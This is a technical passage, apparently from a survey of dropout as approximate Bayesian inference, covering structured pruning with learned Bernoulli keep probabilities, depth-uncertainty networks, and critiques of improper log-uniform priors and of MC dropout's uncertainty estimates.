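A network can keep its accuracy after pruning and still become more or less overconfident, so the compression results don't directly measure calibration. At test time, the structured methods normally remove the noisy units and replace the remaining random quantities with their means. This leaves a single deterministic network, which gives no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Neklyudov and colleagues tried averaging over sampled noise and found almost no gain in accuracy. They concluded that the learned posterior had too little variance to form a useful ensemble. On the VGG network of Louizos and colleagues, averaging recovered a small loss of accuracy.

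The choice between sampling and pruning could matter a great deal under distribution shift. Some MNIST pixels are black in every training image. Only the KL term acts on the weights attached to these pixels, so it drives $\alpha$ up and the pruning rule removes those weights. If one of these pixels is bright in a damaged test image, it has no effect on the pruned network's predictions. In a network that samples its weights from $q$, the pixel would add noise to the predictions, which might make them less confident. Either behavior could be useful, but accuracy on clean test images can't distinguish them.

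### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses variational dropout less for compression and more to put noise on the weights of large models. *Federated Learning via Meta-Variational Dropout* (2025) applies it to federated learning, where many devices train a model together without pooling their data. *BARNN* (2025) extends it to networks that generate sequences, with noise levels that depend on the time step and the network's output so far.

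*Flowing with Confidence* (2026) uses a version in which $\alpha$ is a learned function of the input and a zero-mean Gaussian replaces the log-uniform prior. The model is a flow-matching network, which generates data by gradually transforming random noise. The paper lists earlier applications of the same technique to molecule generation, differential equations and the forces between atoms. Input-dependent noise lets a network learn to be less certain about some inputs than others, but it departs from the usual definition of a posterior over weights, which depends on the training data and is the same for every new input.

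*Push Puppet Networks* (2026) applies pruning with random masks to language models. It learns masks for neurons and attention heads, the components that let a Transformer draw on other parts of a text. It measures how much perplexity, a score based on NLL, varies over 30 draws of the masks, which tests whether the compressed model is stable but not whether its probabilities are calibrated.

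## The view that the noise selects which units to keep

Structured pruning with log-normal noise removes a unit once its noise is too large relative to its mean. Guenter and Sideris return to Bernoulli masks and give each unit its own keep probability, which training drives towards 0 or 1. The masks then select units, and their posterior describes the architecture, in particular how many units each layer needs. Selection happens during ordinary training, so an unneeded unit stops using computation long before training ends.

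### A keep probability for every unit

Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$, and the mask of unit $j$ has prior keep probability $\pi_j$. Together these give the spike-and-slab prior again. A hyper-prior $p(\pi_j)$ favours small keep probabilities. The variational posterior $q$ covers only the masks, which it treats as independent, with posterior keep probability $\theta_j$ for unit $j$. The method uses MAP estimates for the weights and the $\pi_j$, so it does not have to compute the divergence of a point mass from a Gaussian prior, the awkward step in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation.

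Training minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(D \mid W,\Xi)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \sum_j \Big[\mathrm{KL}(\theta_j\,\|\,\pi_j) - \log p(\pi_j)\Big],$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\pi) = \theta\log\frac{\theta}{\pi} + (1-\theta)\log\frac{1-\theta}{1-\pi}.$$

To get the gradient for one unit, separate the two values of its mask. Let $C_1$ be the expected negative log-likelihood of the whole training set with the unit on, and $C_0$ the same quantity with the unit off, both averaged over the other masks. The first term of $L$ is then $\theta C_1 + (1-\theta)C_0$, so

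$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = C_1 - C_0 + \log\frac{\theta(1-\pi)}{(1-\theta)\pi}.$$

The difference $C_0 - C_1$ is the unit's benefit: how much the fit improves when the unit is on. For a fixed $\pi$, the gradient is zero when

$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + (C_0 - C_1).$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the data adding the benefit to the prior log-odds. If $\pi = 0.5$, a benefit of 2 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm) gives $\theta = 0.88$, and a benefit of 25 nats gives a $\theta$ that differs from 1 by about $10^{-11}$. Over the 60,000 training images of MNIST, 25 nats is only 0.0004 nats per image, so a tiny average improvement makes the posterior almost certain.

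A prior keep probability of 0.5 would not prune anything, though. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero has no benefit, so its $\theta$ would stay at 0.5. Real units rarely have a negative benefit, because training fits their weights to the same data that measures the benefit. A full posterior over the weights would penalise an extra unit automatically, because it would average over many settings of the unit's weights that fit badly. With point estimates of the weights, the penalty has to come from the prior on the masks.

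### The flattening hyper-prior

The logarithm in the gradient acts as a price. If the unit's benefit exceeds it, $\theta$ rises, and otherwise $\theta$ falls. Guenter and Sideris want this price to be the same at every value of $\theta$, so that a unit with unlucky initial weights does not face a higher price just because its $\theta$ has already dropped. They require

$$\log\frac{\theta(1-\pi)}{(1-\theta)\pi} = -\log\gamma, \qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

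and look for a hyper-prior that makes it true. For a given $\theta$, the best $\pi$ minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\theta\,\|\,\pi) - \log p(\pi)$, which means that

$$\frac{\pi-\theta}{\pi(1-\pi)} = \frac{p'(\pi)}{p(\pi)}.$$

Solving the flatness condition for $\theta$ gives $\theta = \pi/(\pi+\gamma(1-\pi))$. Substituting this leaves a differential equation for the hyper-prior and its solution:

$$\frac{p'(\pi)}{p(\pi)} = -\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\pi}, \qquad p(\pi) = \frac{1-\gamma}{-\log\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma+(1-\gamma)\pi}.$$

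For values of $\pi$ well above $\gamma$, the density is roughly proportional to $1/\pi$, like the log-uniform prior behind variational Gaussian dropout, but its total mass is finite. With $-\log\gamma = 25$, half of that mass lies below a keep probability of 0.000004. The gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = C_1 - C_0 - \log\gamma,$$

so $-\log\gamma$ is the survival threshold. A unit stays in the network only if its benefit settles above this number.

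Generalized Dropout, which Suraj Srinivas and Venkatesh Babu proposed in 2016, shows what happens without a flat price. It also learns keep probabilities, but it uses the same parameter for $\pi$ and $\theta$ and gives it a Beta hyper-prior. The KL divergence is then zero, and the price is the slope of the negative log Beta density:

$$\frac{1-a}{\theta} - \frac{1-b}{1-\theta}.$$

With $a = 0.099$ and $b = 0.99$, the values Guenter and Sideris used in their comparison, the penalty is 7 nats at $\theta = 0.13$, 11 at 0.08 and 30 at 0.03. If a unit starts badly, its penalty rises and it has little chance to recover. On MNIST, Guenter and Sideris had to start $\theta$ at 0.08 in a fully connected network, and moving the starting value by less than 0.05 made the results uncompetitive.

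The flattening hyper-prior may be more elaborate than necessary. Fixing $\pi$ at about $e^{-25}$ would make the penalty per unit increase in $\theta$ fairly flat, at 20 nats when $\theta = 0.01$ and 30 nats when $\theta = 0.99$. Units close to the threshold would keep an intermediate $\theta$. The 2022 experiments compare the flattening hyper-prior with Beta hyper-priors but not with this simpler choice.

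The threshold also has to grow with the data set. A unit's benefit is a sum over training examples, so doubling the data roughly doubles the benefit, and more units would survive under a fixed $\gamma$. Guenter and Sideris recommend matching $\gamma$ to the number of examples. They used a threshold of 25 nats for a small network on MNIST, and later one of 17,500 nats for layers of an ImageNet network, which is 0.014 nats per image. With the larger threshold, the density of the hyper-prior is $e^{17{,}500}$ times as high at $\pi = 0$ as at $\pi = 1$. This hyper-prior makes more sense as a penalty on network size, which an engineer sets according to how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller network. It is hard to defend as a belief that anyone held before seeing the data.

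### Estimating the benefit of a unit

Computing $C_1$ and $C_0$ exactly would require running the network with every combination of the other masks. The sampling estimator draws one set of masks, runs a minibatch, flips the mask of one unit and runs the minibatch again. The difference in loss, scaled up to the full data set, is unbiased and has fairly low variance. But a network with 400 hidden units needs 401 forward passes for each update. Flipping several masks at once would save passes, but the estimator must then reweight the results by probability ratios, which can be large enough to make the variance unmanageable.

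The Taylor estimator avoids the extra passes by treating the mask as if it could vary continuously:

$$C_1 - C_0 \approx \frac{\partial C}{\partial \xi}.$$

Backpropagation already computes everything in this derivative. The formula is the same as the straight-through estimator, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had introduced on empirical grounds. Their estimator treats a random 0/1 switch as the identity function when passing gradients backwards. This approximation is biased, but Guenter and Sideris show that the bias vanishes as the unit's outgoing weights go to zero, so it works best for units that are about to be removed.

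The Taylor estimator can be badly wrong for a unit with large weights. Suppose a unit adds $a\xi$ to an output that should be 1, where $\xi$ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and the cost is $\tfrac12(1-a\xi)^2$. If $a = 0.1$, switching the unit on changes the cost by −0.095. The derivative is −0.1 with the unit off and −0.09 with it on, both close to the true change. If $a = 1$, the true change is −0.5, but the derivative is −1 with the unit off and 0 with it on, so a unit that fits the data perfectly looks useless whenever it is on. Guenter and Sideris suggest a hybrid that applies the sampling estimator to the few units with the largest weights and the Taylor estimator to the rest.

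They also tried the Concrete relaxation at a temperature of 0.1, but it pruned less than the Taylor estimator. Starting from a network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, it kept about 60 and 39 units on average, while the Taylor estimator kept 50 and 30. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 98.25 per cent compared with 98.13 per cent. On a small convolutional network, the Taylor estimator raised the time per epoch only from about 7 to 9 seconds before any pruning took effect.

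### Why every mask ends at 0 or 1

With the best $\pi$ for each $\theta$ inserted, the KL divergence and the hyper-prior together reduce to $-\theta\log\gamma$ plus a constant. The objective is then

$$L(W,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(D \mid W,\Xi)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 - \log\gamma\sum_j\theta_j .$$

For each unit, the first term is $\theta_j C_1 + (1-\theta_j)C_0$, so the whole objective is linear in any single $\theta_j$ when everything else is fixed. A linear function on the interval from 0 to 1 always has a minimum at an endpoint, even if it is flat. So there is always a best network in which every mask is certainly on or certainly off.

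In Concrete Dropout, the KL divergence contains the entropy $H(\theta)$ of the mask, which favors a drop rate near 0.5. Here, choosing the best $\pi$ adds exactly $H(\theta)$ to the loss and cancels that effect. Certainty about the masks therefore comes from fitting the prior to the posterior under this hyper-prior, and it would occur with ten training examples as well as with ten million. A unit with a benefit of 2 nats has $\theta = 0.88$ when $\pi$ is fixed at 0.5. Under the flattening hyper-prior, it has $\theta = 1$ if the threshold is 1 nat and $\theta = 0$ if the threshold is 3 nats.

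*Concurrent Training and Layer Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (Guenter and Sideris, 2024) proves this result for masks that multiply whole layers. A skip connection carries the input past a removed layer, as in automatic depth determination. The paper also proves that no setting with a $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1 is a local minimum, and that stochastic gradient descent converges to a network with fixed masks if the weights stay bounded and the gradients are noisy enough. *Complexity-Aware Training of Deep Neural Networks for Optimal Structure Discovery* (Guenter and Sideris, 2024) extends the proof to pruning units and layers together.

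The layer-pruning analysis shows that setting a layer's $\theta$ and its outgoing weights to zero always gives a local minimum in those variables, whatever the rest of the network does. Training can therefore permanently remove a useful layer if its $\theta$ falls too far before its weights have learned anything. The flat penalty lowers this risk but does not eliminate it, because a layer with a low $\theta$ is seldom active and so seldom gets a gradient. In experiments with residual networks, Guenter and Sideris started each $\theta$ at 0.75 and raised the threshold gradually from zero over the first 105 of 182 epochs.

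### Two interchangeable units

Even with a fixed prior and no hyper-prior, independent masks can't represent some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose that units A and B each add 1 to an output that should be 1, and that the training data are precise enough to rule out outputs of 0 and 2. The network fits if exactly one of the units is on. With a prior keep probability of 0.5 for both, the exact posterior over the masks is

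| Mask of A | Mask of B | Exact posterior | Independent masks, $\theta = 0.5$ | Independent masks, $\theta = 1$ and $0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Under the exact posterior, each unit has a marginal keep probability of 0.5. Independent masks with these probabilities would put half of their mass on networks that the data exclude, so the divergence from such a $q$ to the posterior is infinite. The best factorised $q$ keeps one unit, say A, and drops the other. Its divergence to the posterior is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, which equals the posterior uncertainty about which unit to keep.

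This loss does no harm where A and B behave alike. On MNIST, they might both respond to the same stroke in every training image, but only one might respond on a blurred or rotated digit. The exact posterior would then give equal weight to two different predictions, while the factorised posterior would give only one of them, with no sign of the disagreement. If a layer has ten such pairs, the factorised posterior discards $10\log 2$ nats and keeps one of 1,024 equally plausible networks.

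### Results on MNIST

Guenter and Sideris trained the fully connected network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units ten times from different random weights, with a threshold of 25 nats. All $\theta$ started at 0.5. For most units $\theta$ rose at first, and hardly any units disappeared during the first five epochs. Most of the pruning happened between epochs 5 and 15. On average, 49.5 units remained in the first hidden layer and 29.5 in the second, and the network lost 87.6 per cent of its weights. Accuracy was 98.13 per cent, compared with 98.46 per cent without pruning.

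They repeated the experiment from smaller starting networks and compared the outcome with their own implementation of Generalized Dropout, which they call SAL.

| Starting units | Flattening: units left | Accuracy | Generalized Dropout: units left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300, 100 | 49.5, 29.5 | 98.13% | 66.3, 54.1 | 98.20% |
| 150, 50 | 49.5, 30.4 | 98.11% | 44.2, 33.1 | 97.83% |
| 50, 30 | 45.6, 26.8 | 97.98% | 22.0, 17.8 | 96.96% |

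With the flattening hyper-prior, the final network size was nearly the same from every starting size, whereas with Generalized Dropout it depended on the starting size. The hyper-prior's results also varied much less between runs. From the largest starting network, the standard deviation of the first layer's final size was 1.9 units with the hyper-prior and 9.1 with Generalized Dropout. This is good evidence for the claim about initialisation, although proponents of the hyper-prior chose the settings for Generalized Dropout.

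Starting with a large network and pruning it improves accuracy only slightly. An ordinary network with 50 and 30 units, trained without pruning, reached 97.99 per cent, only 0.14 points below the pruned network of about the same size. The method is mainly useful for choosing the network's size, which an engineer would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

On LeNet-5, the method removed 92.4 per cent of the weights and lowered accuracy from 99.20 to 98.97 per cent. Generalized Dropout produced a working network in only 7 of 10 runs. Provable Filter Pruning, a non-Bayesian method that prunes a network after training, removed the same share of weights and reached 98.93 per cent accuracy, so the Bayesian derivation brought no clear advantage in the final result.

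### Larger networks

On CIFAR-10, the same method removed 95.6 per cent of the weights of VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, and accuracy fell from 92.92 to 92.66 per cent. Guenter and Sideris estimate that training the full network takes 3.4 to 4.2 times as much computation as training with this method. The horseshoe method of Louizos and colleagues removed 94.5 per cent of the weights from the same kind of network. But it hardly narrowed the early layers, which account for most of the computation, so each forward pass takes 71 per cent more computation than in the network pruned by the first method.

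When Guenter and Sideris pruned whole layers on MNIST, the starting size made little difference. Fully connected networks with 10, 20 and 50 hidden layers each ended with about two layers and an accuracy between 98.2 and 98.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold of 250 nats, a 56-layer residual network kept 34 layers on average and a 110-layer one kept 41. With a threshold of 800 nats, they kept 22 and 24. Starting size therefore matters more on harder data, at least when the threshold is low.

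One threshold for the whole network also stopped working well on CIFAR-100. The widest layers were never removed, although they contain the most weights, until Guenter and Sideris multiplied the threshold for these layers by five. The complexity-aware method sets the thresholds automatically. It penalizes each unit and layer for the computation and memory it adds, given the current keep probabilities of its neighbours, so a unit's penalty is larger when the layers next to it are wide. The user still sets the overall strength of the penalty, the balance between computation and memory, and an extra penalty for each layer.

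The ImageNet results come from ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of about 76 per cent without pruning.

| Masks on | Accuracy | Layers left | Weights removed | Computation removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 74.08% | 50 | 37% | 45% |
| Layers | 74.82% | 37 | 22% | 26% |
| Units and layers | 74.80% | 38 | 25% | 48% |

The combined method removed nearly half of the computation and cut total training time by a third, while lowering accuracy by about one point. In this experiment, some keep probabilities had not reached 0 or 1 by epoch 80 of 100, so Guenter and Sideris rounded them to the nearer value. The theorem describes the optimum, which a real training run may not reach.

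Once the masks are fixed, nothing in the network is random. Like the pruned networks of the previous section, it therefore gives no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The experiments measure accuracy, size and computation. They support the claim that the method is robust to initial weights and, with some exceptions, to starting size, but they don't test the networks on blurred or adversarial images.

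### Reinforcement learning and task vectors

Guenter and Sideris (2025), in *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, apply the masks to agents that learn to control simulated robots. Large networks can improve these agents, especially when a separate network first expands the robot's state into many features, but large networks also need far more computation. The masks multiply the outputs of units in this feature network and in the networks that choose and evaluate actions. In three of four environments, the lightest of three pruning settings removed at least half of the parameters and kept at least 95 per cent of the large agent's score. Each score is the agent's best from the last fifth of training, so the scores somewhat overstate the performance of all the agents.

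When choosing an action, the agent multiplies each unit by $\theta$ instead of sampling a mask, to avoid adding noise to its behaviour. Gal and Ghahramani's agent sampled masks in order to explore, so its Bernoulli variables expressed uncertainty about how to act. In this agent, the Bernoulli variables are used only during training, to find a smaller network.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Task Vector Composition*, select a different kind of component, blocks of task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning on a task. Adding several task vectors to the original weights, each multiplied by a coefficient, combines what the model learned from several tasks. Zhang and colleagues split each task vector into blocks and put a spike-and-slab prior on the coefficients $z$. A second network takes the input and predicts, for each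 block, the probability of including it and the mean and variance of its coefficient, so the selection can differ from one image to the next.

Their variational posterior also treats the inclusion variables as independent. Sampling them made training unstable, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the Bernoulli draw with a deterministic gate. It keeps a coefficient only if

$$|z| \ge \psi_1(1+\psi_2\,U),$$

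where $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are learned. The score $U$ is high if the coefficient changes a lot with small changes in the input or lies far from its average over the batch. With $\psi_1 = 0.1$ and $\psi_2 = 1$, a coefficient of 0.15 survives if $U = 0.2$, because the threshold is 0.12, but not if $U = 1$, because the threshold is 0.2. They report better results than earlier ways of combining task vectors on every data set they tried. But the gate uses uncertainty to decide what to leave out, and then gives a single answer. Two images with the same prediction may have had very different values of $U$, and the user would not see this.

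### Averaging over depth instead of choosing it

Selection variables do not have to end in a single choice. Depth Uncertainty Networks, which Javier Antorán, James Allingham and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato introduced in 2020, keep a posterior over the number of layers and average over it. The network can make a prediction after each of its blocks, so one forward pass gives the predictions for all depths. If $\alpha_d$ is the posterior probability of depth $d$ and $\beta_d$ its prior probability, the ELBO is

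$$\sum_d \alpha_d \log p(D \mid W, d) - \sum_d \alpha_d\log\frac{\alpha_d}{\beta_d}.$$

The prior is fixed, so the entropy of $\alpha$ stays in the objective. For given weights, the maximum is at $\alpha_d \propto \beta_d\, p(D \mid W,d)$, which is the exact posterior over depth. Using a single variable with one probability per depth also avoids the problem with interchangeable units, because it can give two alternatives half the probability each without giving any to their combination. For example, if three depths are equally likely beforehand and have log-likelihoods of −1,000, −1,000 and −1,001, their posterior probabilities are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, a split that the flattening hyper-prior would never leave in a network. The final prediction is the average of the predictions at the three depths, weighted by these probabilities.

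Antorán and colleagues reported accuracy, calibration and robustness to dataset shift that were competitive with methods that need more computation. However, the weights are still point estimates, and all depths share them, so the predictions being averaged may be much more alike than those of separately trained networks. The posterior over depth can also become narrow. If two depths differ by 10 nats over 50,000 training images, which is only 0.0002 nats per image, the worse one has a probability of about 0.00005. Averaging over depth therefore contributes to the uncertainty only if several depths fit the training set almost equally well.

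## The objection that this is not Bayesian inference

Approximate Bayesian inference needs a posterior that exists, a way to measure how far an approximation is from it, and an approximation that behaves like it. Critics have found problems with dropout on each point. Some affect only one version of the method, and most have at least a partial answer.

### The log-uniform prior gives no valid posterior

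The log-uniform prior behind variational Gaussian dropout, $p(w) \propto 1/|w|$, has infinite total mass. Statisticians call such a prior improper, and often use one safely because the data can still make the posterior proper. For example, a flat prior on the mean of a Gaussian gives a proper posterior after a single observation. Hron and colleagues prove that in neural networks, the log-uniform prior generally gives an improper posterior.

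Take one weight $w$ and hold the others fixed. Suppose that the likelihood is continuous in $w$ and positive at $w=0$. Then it stays above some positive number $r$ on an interval from $-\delta$ to $\delta$. The integral that should normalise the posterior is therefore at least

$$\int_{-\delta}^{\delta} \frac{r}{|w|}\,dw = 2r\int_0^{\delta}\frac{dw}{w} = \infty .$$

The condition requires only that removing one connection does not make the training labels impossible, which is true of networks with the usual activation functions and Gaussian or softmax outputs.

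Large weights can cause the same failure. Consider logistic regression with one weight, $p(y=1 \mid x,w) = 1/(1+e^{-xw})$, and one observation, $x=1$ and $y=1$. For any $k>0$, the likelihood is at least $1/(1+e^{-k})$ whenever $w \ge k$, so the posterior mass above $k$ is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k}}\int_k^{\infty}\frac{dw}{w} = \infty .$$

A posterior like this has no mean. It has no MAP estimate either, because its density goes to infinity at zero.

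An obvious repair is to allow only weights whose size lies between two limits, $a$ and $b$. The prior is then proper, but the answer depends on the limits. In the logistic example, the likelihoods of $w$ and $-w$ add up to 1, so the normalising integral is $\log(b/a)$ and the posterior mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[w \mid D] = \frac{2}{\log(b/a)}\,\log\frac{\cosh(b/2)}{\cosh(a/2)} .$$

| Smallest size allowed, $a$ | Largest size allowed, $b$ | Posterior mean |
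|---|---|---|
| $10^{-100}$ | 10 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 72 |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{6}$ | 36,000 |

All four answers come from one observation. Hron and colleagues show that as the range widens, the mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how fast each limit moves. It goes to infinity when both limits move at the same rate on a logarithmic scale. The limits move in roughly this way when a computer switches to a floating-point format with a wider range, and floating-point numbers were part of the original motivation for the prior. Anyone who truncates the prior therefore has to justify the limits as a belief about the weights.

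Yet the method removes most of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy, so its objective must have some merit. Hron and colleagues suggest treating the objective as penalised maximum likelihood, like the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of coefficients. For $q(w) = \mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)$, the KL term is a finite penalty that strictly increases with $\mu^2/\sigma^2$, so it pushes means towards zero and variances up, while the likelihood term pulls the weights towards values that fit the data. The penalty is finite because it involves the average of $\log|w|$, which has a finite integral near zero, unlike $1/|w|$.

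The optimum depends on $q$ being Gaussian. In the logistic example, with $1/|w|$ as the unnormalised prior, no Gaussian $q$ can raise the objective above 2.05. But a $q$ equal to the posterior truncated at $a$ and $b$ reaches $\log\log(b/a)$, which grows without bound as the range widens. With $b = 10$, it is 2.2 for $a = 0.001$ and 5.4 for $a = 10^{-100}$. A more flexible $q$ would therefore make the optimum disappear, whereas in ordinary variational inference it brings the result closer to the posterior.

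Under the penalised likelihood interpretation, the objective is no longer a lower bound on $\log p(D)$, because $p(D)$ is infinite. The fitted variance $\sigma^2$ does not approximate a posterior variance, so it does not measure the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data. The usual Bayesian explanation for sparsity, that the posterior favours simpler networks, also fails, as does the related argument from description length. But the penalty's coefficient can be chosen freely, so dividing the KL term by three, as Kingma and colleagues did, needs no Bayesian justification.

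This objection does not apply to Bernoulli dropout with a Gaussian prior. Nalisnick and colleagues also point out that it does not apply to their scale mixtures, which are standard priors. That defence requires a slab of finite width, so it does not cover dropout without weight decay.

### The posterior sits where the prior has no probability

With Bernoulli dropout, the problem is instead that the KL divergence from $q$ to a Gaussian prior is undefined. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is defined only if $q$ gives zero probability to every set that has zero probability under $p$. Here $q$ puts all its mass on a finite set of weight settings, one for each combination of masks, and a Gaussian prior gives any finite set zero probability. The divergence from $q$ to the posterior is undefined for the same reason.

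Gaussian dropout has the same problem when all of a unit's outgoing weights share one noise variable. The noise can only scale the whole row, so $q$ puts all its probability on a line through the origin. In two or more dimensions, that line has zero probability under the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani avoided the problem by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. Gal's thesis offers another way out, which rounds both distributions to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues prove that the two repairs lead to the same place. As the Gaussians narrow or the grid becomes finer, the KL divergence splits into a term that goes to infinity and a finite remainder. The infinite term is the same for every $q$ of this kind, so it can't affect which one is best. They call the remainder the Quasi-KL divergence:

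$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{w \in S} q(w)\,\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} ,$$

where $S$ is the set of points that $q$ uses, $q(w)$ is the probability of a point and $p(w)$ is the prior density there.

Suppose a single weight equals $m$ with probability 0.8 and zero otherwise, and its prior is a standard normal. The Quasi-KL is $0.42 + 0.4m^2$, or 0.82 for $m=1$ and 2.02 for $m=2$. Replacing the two point masses with Gaussians of standard deviation 0.01 gives ordinary KL divergences of 4.0 and 5.2. With a standard deviation of $10^{-33}$, they are 75.4 and 76.6. The difference between $m=1$ and $m=2$ is always 1.2. Training depends only on such differences, so its result is the same in all three cases.

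The repair also avoids Gal's assumption that the learned weights look like random Gaussian vectors, and the assumption that the expected squared length of a row grows with the number of weights in it. Hron and colleagues note that modern networks scale their initial weights to keep this length about constant. A second theorem extends the smoothing argument to lines and planes, so it also covers shared Gaussian noise.

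It remains unclear whether minimising the Quasi-KL gives a good posterior. Hron and colleagues tested it on a case with a known answer, approximating a Gaussian in many dimensions by one confined to fewer. The best solution is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. If the target has variance 4 in one direction and 1 in another, the best one-dimensional approximation lies along the first and has the correct variance of 4. This is sensible, but the approximation includes no uncertainty in the other direction.

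The Quasi-KL is also not a true divergence, since its minimum is not zero. Let $Z_S$ be the sum of the target density over the points in $S$, and let $p_S$ be the target restricted to those points and rescaled to add up to 1. Then

$$\mathrm{QKL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_S) - \log Z_S .$$

The value is low only if the points lie where the density is high and $q$ gives them probabilities in the right proportions. But the resulting objective no longer bounds $\log p(D)$. An engineer who uses it to compare prior length scales or noise levels may choose the settings under which masked weights happen to fit best. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why users of MC dropout usually have to choose these settings on validation data.

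The problem does not arise if $q$ is a distribution over only the masks, as in Guenter and Sideris's method, because the masks' prior and posterior share the same finite set of values. But the weights then need some other penalty, such as weight decay, or the network may overfit.

### The spread does not shrink with more data

Even with a sound objective, a posterior should narrow as data accumulate. Ian Osband argued in 2016 that the dropout distribution does not do this. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the argument into a lemma. Suppose that training with a fixed drop rate minimises

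$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\mathrm{loss}(x_i,y_i;\,\Xi M)\big] + R(M),$$

where $R$ is a fixed regulariser. Copying every example a thousand times leaves the average loss unchanged. The best weights $M$ are therefore the same, and since the masks also have the same distribution, so are the predictions and their spread. An agent that uses this spread to decide what to explore can't distinguish an outcome it has seen once from one it has seen a thousand times.

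The error is easy to measure in a model with one weight $w$, where each label equals $w$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 and $w$ has a standard normal prior. If the $N$ labels have mean 1, the exact posterior is Gaussian with mean $N/(N+1)$ and variance $1/(N+1)$. Its standard deviation is 0.10 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000.

Dropout with a keep probability of 0.9 replaces the weight with $m\xi$. Without weight decay, the expected squared error for a label of 1 is

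$$\mathbb{E}(1-m\xi)^2 = 0.1 + 0.9(1-m)^2 ,$$

and the spread of the actual labels adds only a constant. The best value is $m=1$, so the standard deviation across masks is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1} = 0.30$ at both sample sizes. If the labels had mean 5, it would be 1.5, although the exact posterior would be no wider than before.

The lemma assumes a fixed regulariser, but Foong, Burt and colleagues note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) that Gal's derivation requires weight decay to fall as the data set grows. In the one-weight model, this makes the problem slightly worse, because the best weight becomes $m = N/(N+1)$ and the spread therefore increases with more data.

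| Examples | Exact posterior | Drop rate 0.1, no weight decay | Drop rate 0.1, correct weight decay | Learned drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | $2\times10^{-11}$ |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 | below $10^{-1000}$ |

The last column tests the most common reply, which is to learn the drop rate as Concrete Dropout does. With the weight decay and entropy terms of Gal and Ghahramani's objective, the best drop rate satisfies

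$$\log\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{N^2}{2(N+1)} .$$

The spread now shrinks exponentially, whereas the exact standard deviation falls only as $1/\sqrt N$. After 100 examples, dropout gives almost no uncertainty to a weight that the data determine only to within about 0.1. In wide layers dropout can instead overstate the uncertainty, because the entropy term keeps drop rates high, as it did in Gal and colleagues' straight-line experiment. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation in the limit, but note that nothing guarantees how fast it converges or how much error remains.

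Learned Gaussian noise does better here. If $q$ is $\mathcal{N}(\mu,\alpha\mu^2)$ and $\alpha$ is small, the best variance is about $1/N$, which gives the correct 0.10 and 0.01. So in this example, dropout has nearly the right width in the version with the invalid posterior, but not in the version with a proper prior.

Nalisnick and colleagues reply that a prior should not change with the data. We can test whether this defends MC dropout against the objection by computing the posterior that their prior implies. In the one-weight model, the prior puts probability 0.1 on a weight of exactly zero and 0.9 on a standard normal slab. After 100 labels with mean 1, the posterior probability that the weight is zero falls to about $4\times10^{-22}$. The remaining uncertainty is within the slab, with a standard deviation of 0.10.

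MC dropout still sets the weight to zero in a tenth of its passes, although the data have removed that uncertainty, and it omits the uncertainty that remains within the slab. The reply therefore does not justify using it as a measure of uncertainty. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes a stricter standard that Bengs and colleagues formalised in 2022, under which epistemic uncertainty must fall as training data increase. It applies this standard by training on progressively larger subsets of CIFAR-10.

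This does not prove that MC dropout's spread stays constant in a deep network, where new examples also change the weights. But nothing in the method makes the spread fall at the right rate as examples are added. A related problem, identified in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), is that the drop rate controls both the strength of regularisation and the size of the uncertainty. The rate that gives the best accuracy may not give the right spread.

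Osband and colleagues propose an ensemble instead. Each member fits labels with fresh noise added, and its regulariser pulls it towards its own random draw from the prior. In the one-weight model, a member with noisy labels $\tilde y_i$ and prior draw $\tilde w$ ends at

$$\frac{\tilde w + \sum_i \tilde y_i}{N+1},$$

which has variance $(N+1)/(N+1)^2 = 1/(N+1)$, exactly that of the posterior. For deep networks they add a fixed random network to each member's output, which no longer guarantees an exact posterior. They tested this on a game in which an agent must move right at every one of up to 60 steps to get a reward, while each move to the right costs a little. Random exploration needs a number of episodes that doubles with each extra step. With 20 members, the number grew roughly as the cube of the number of steps. Dropout performed poorly on the same task.

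### Point masses compared with a known posterior

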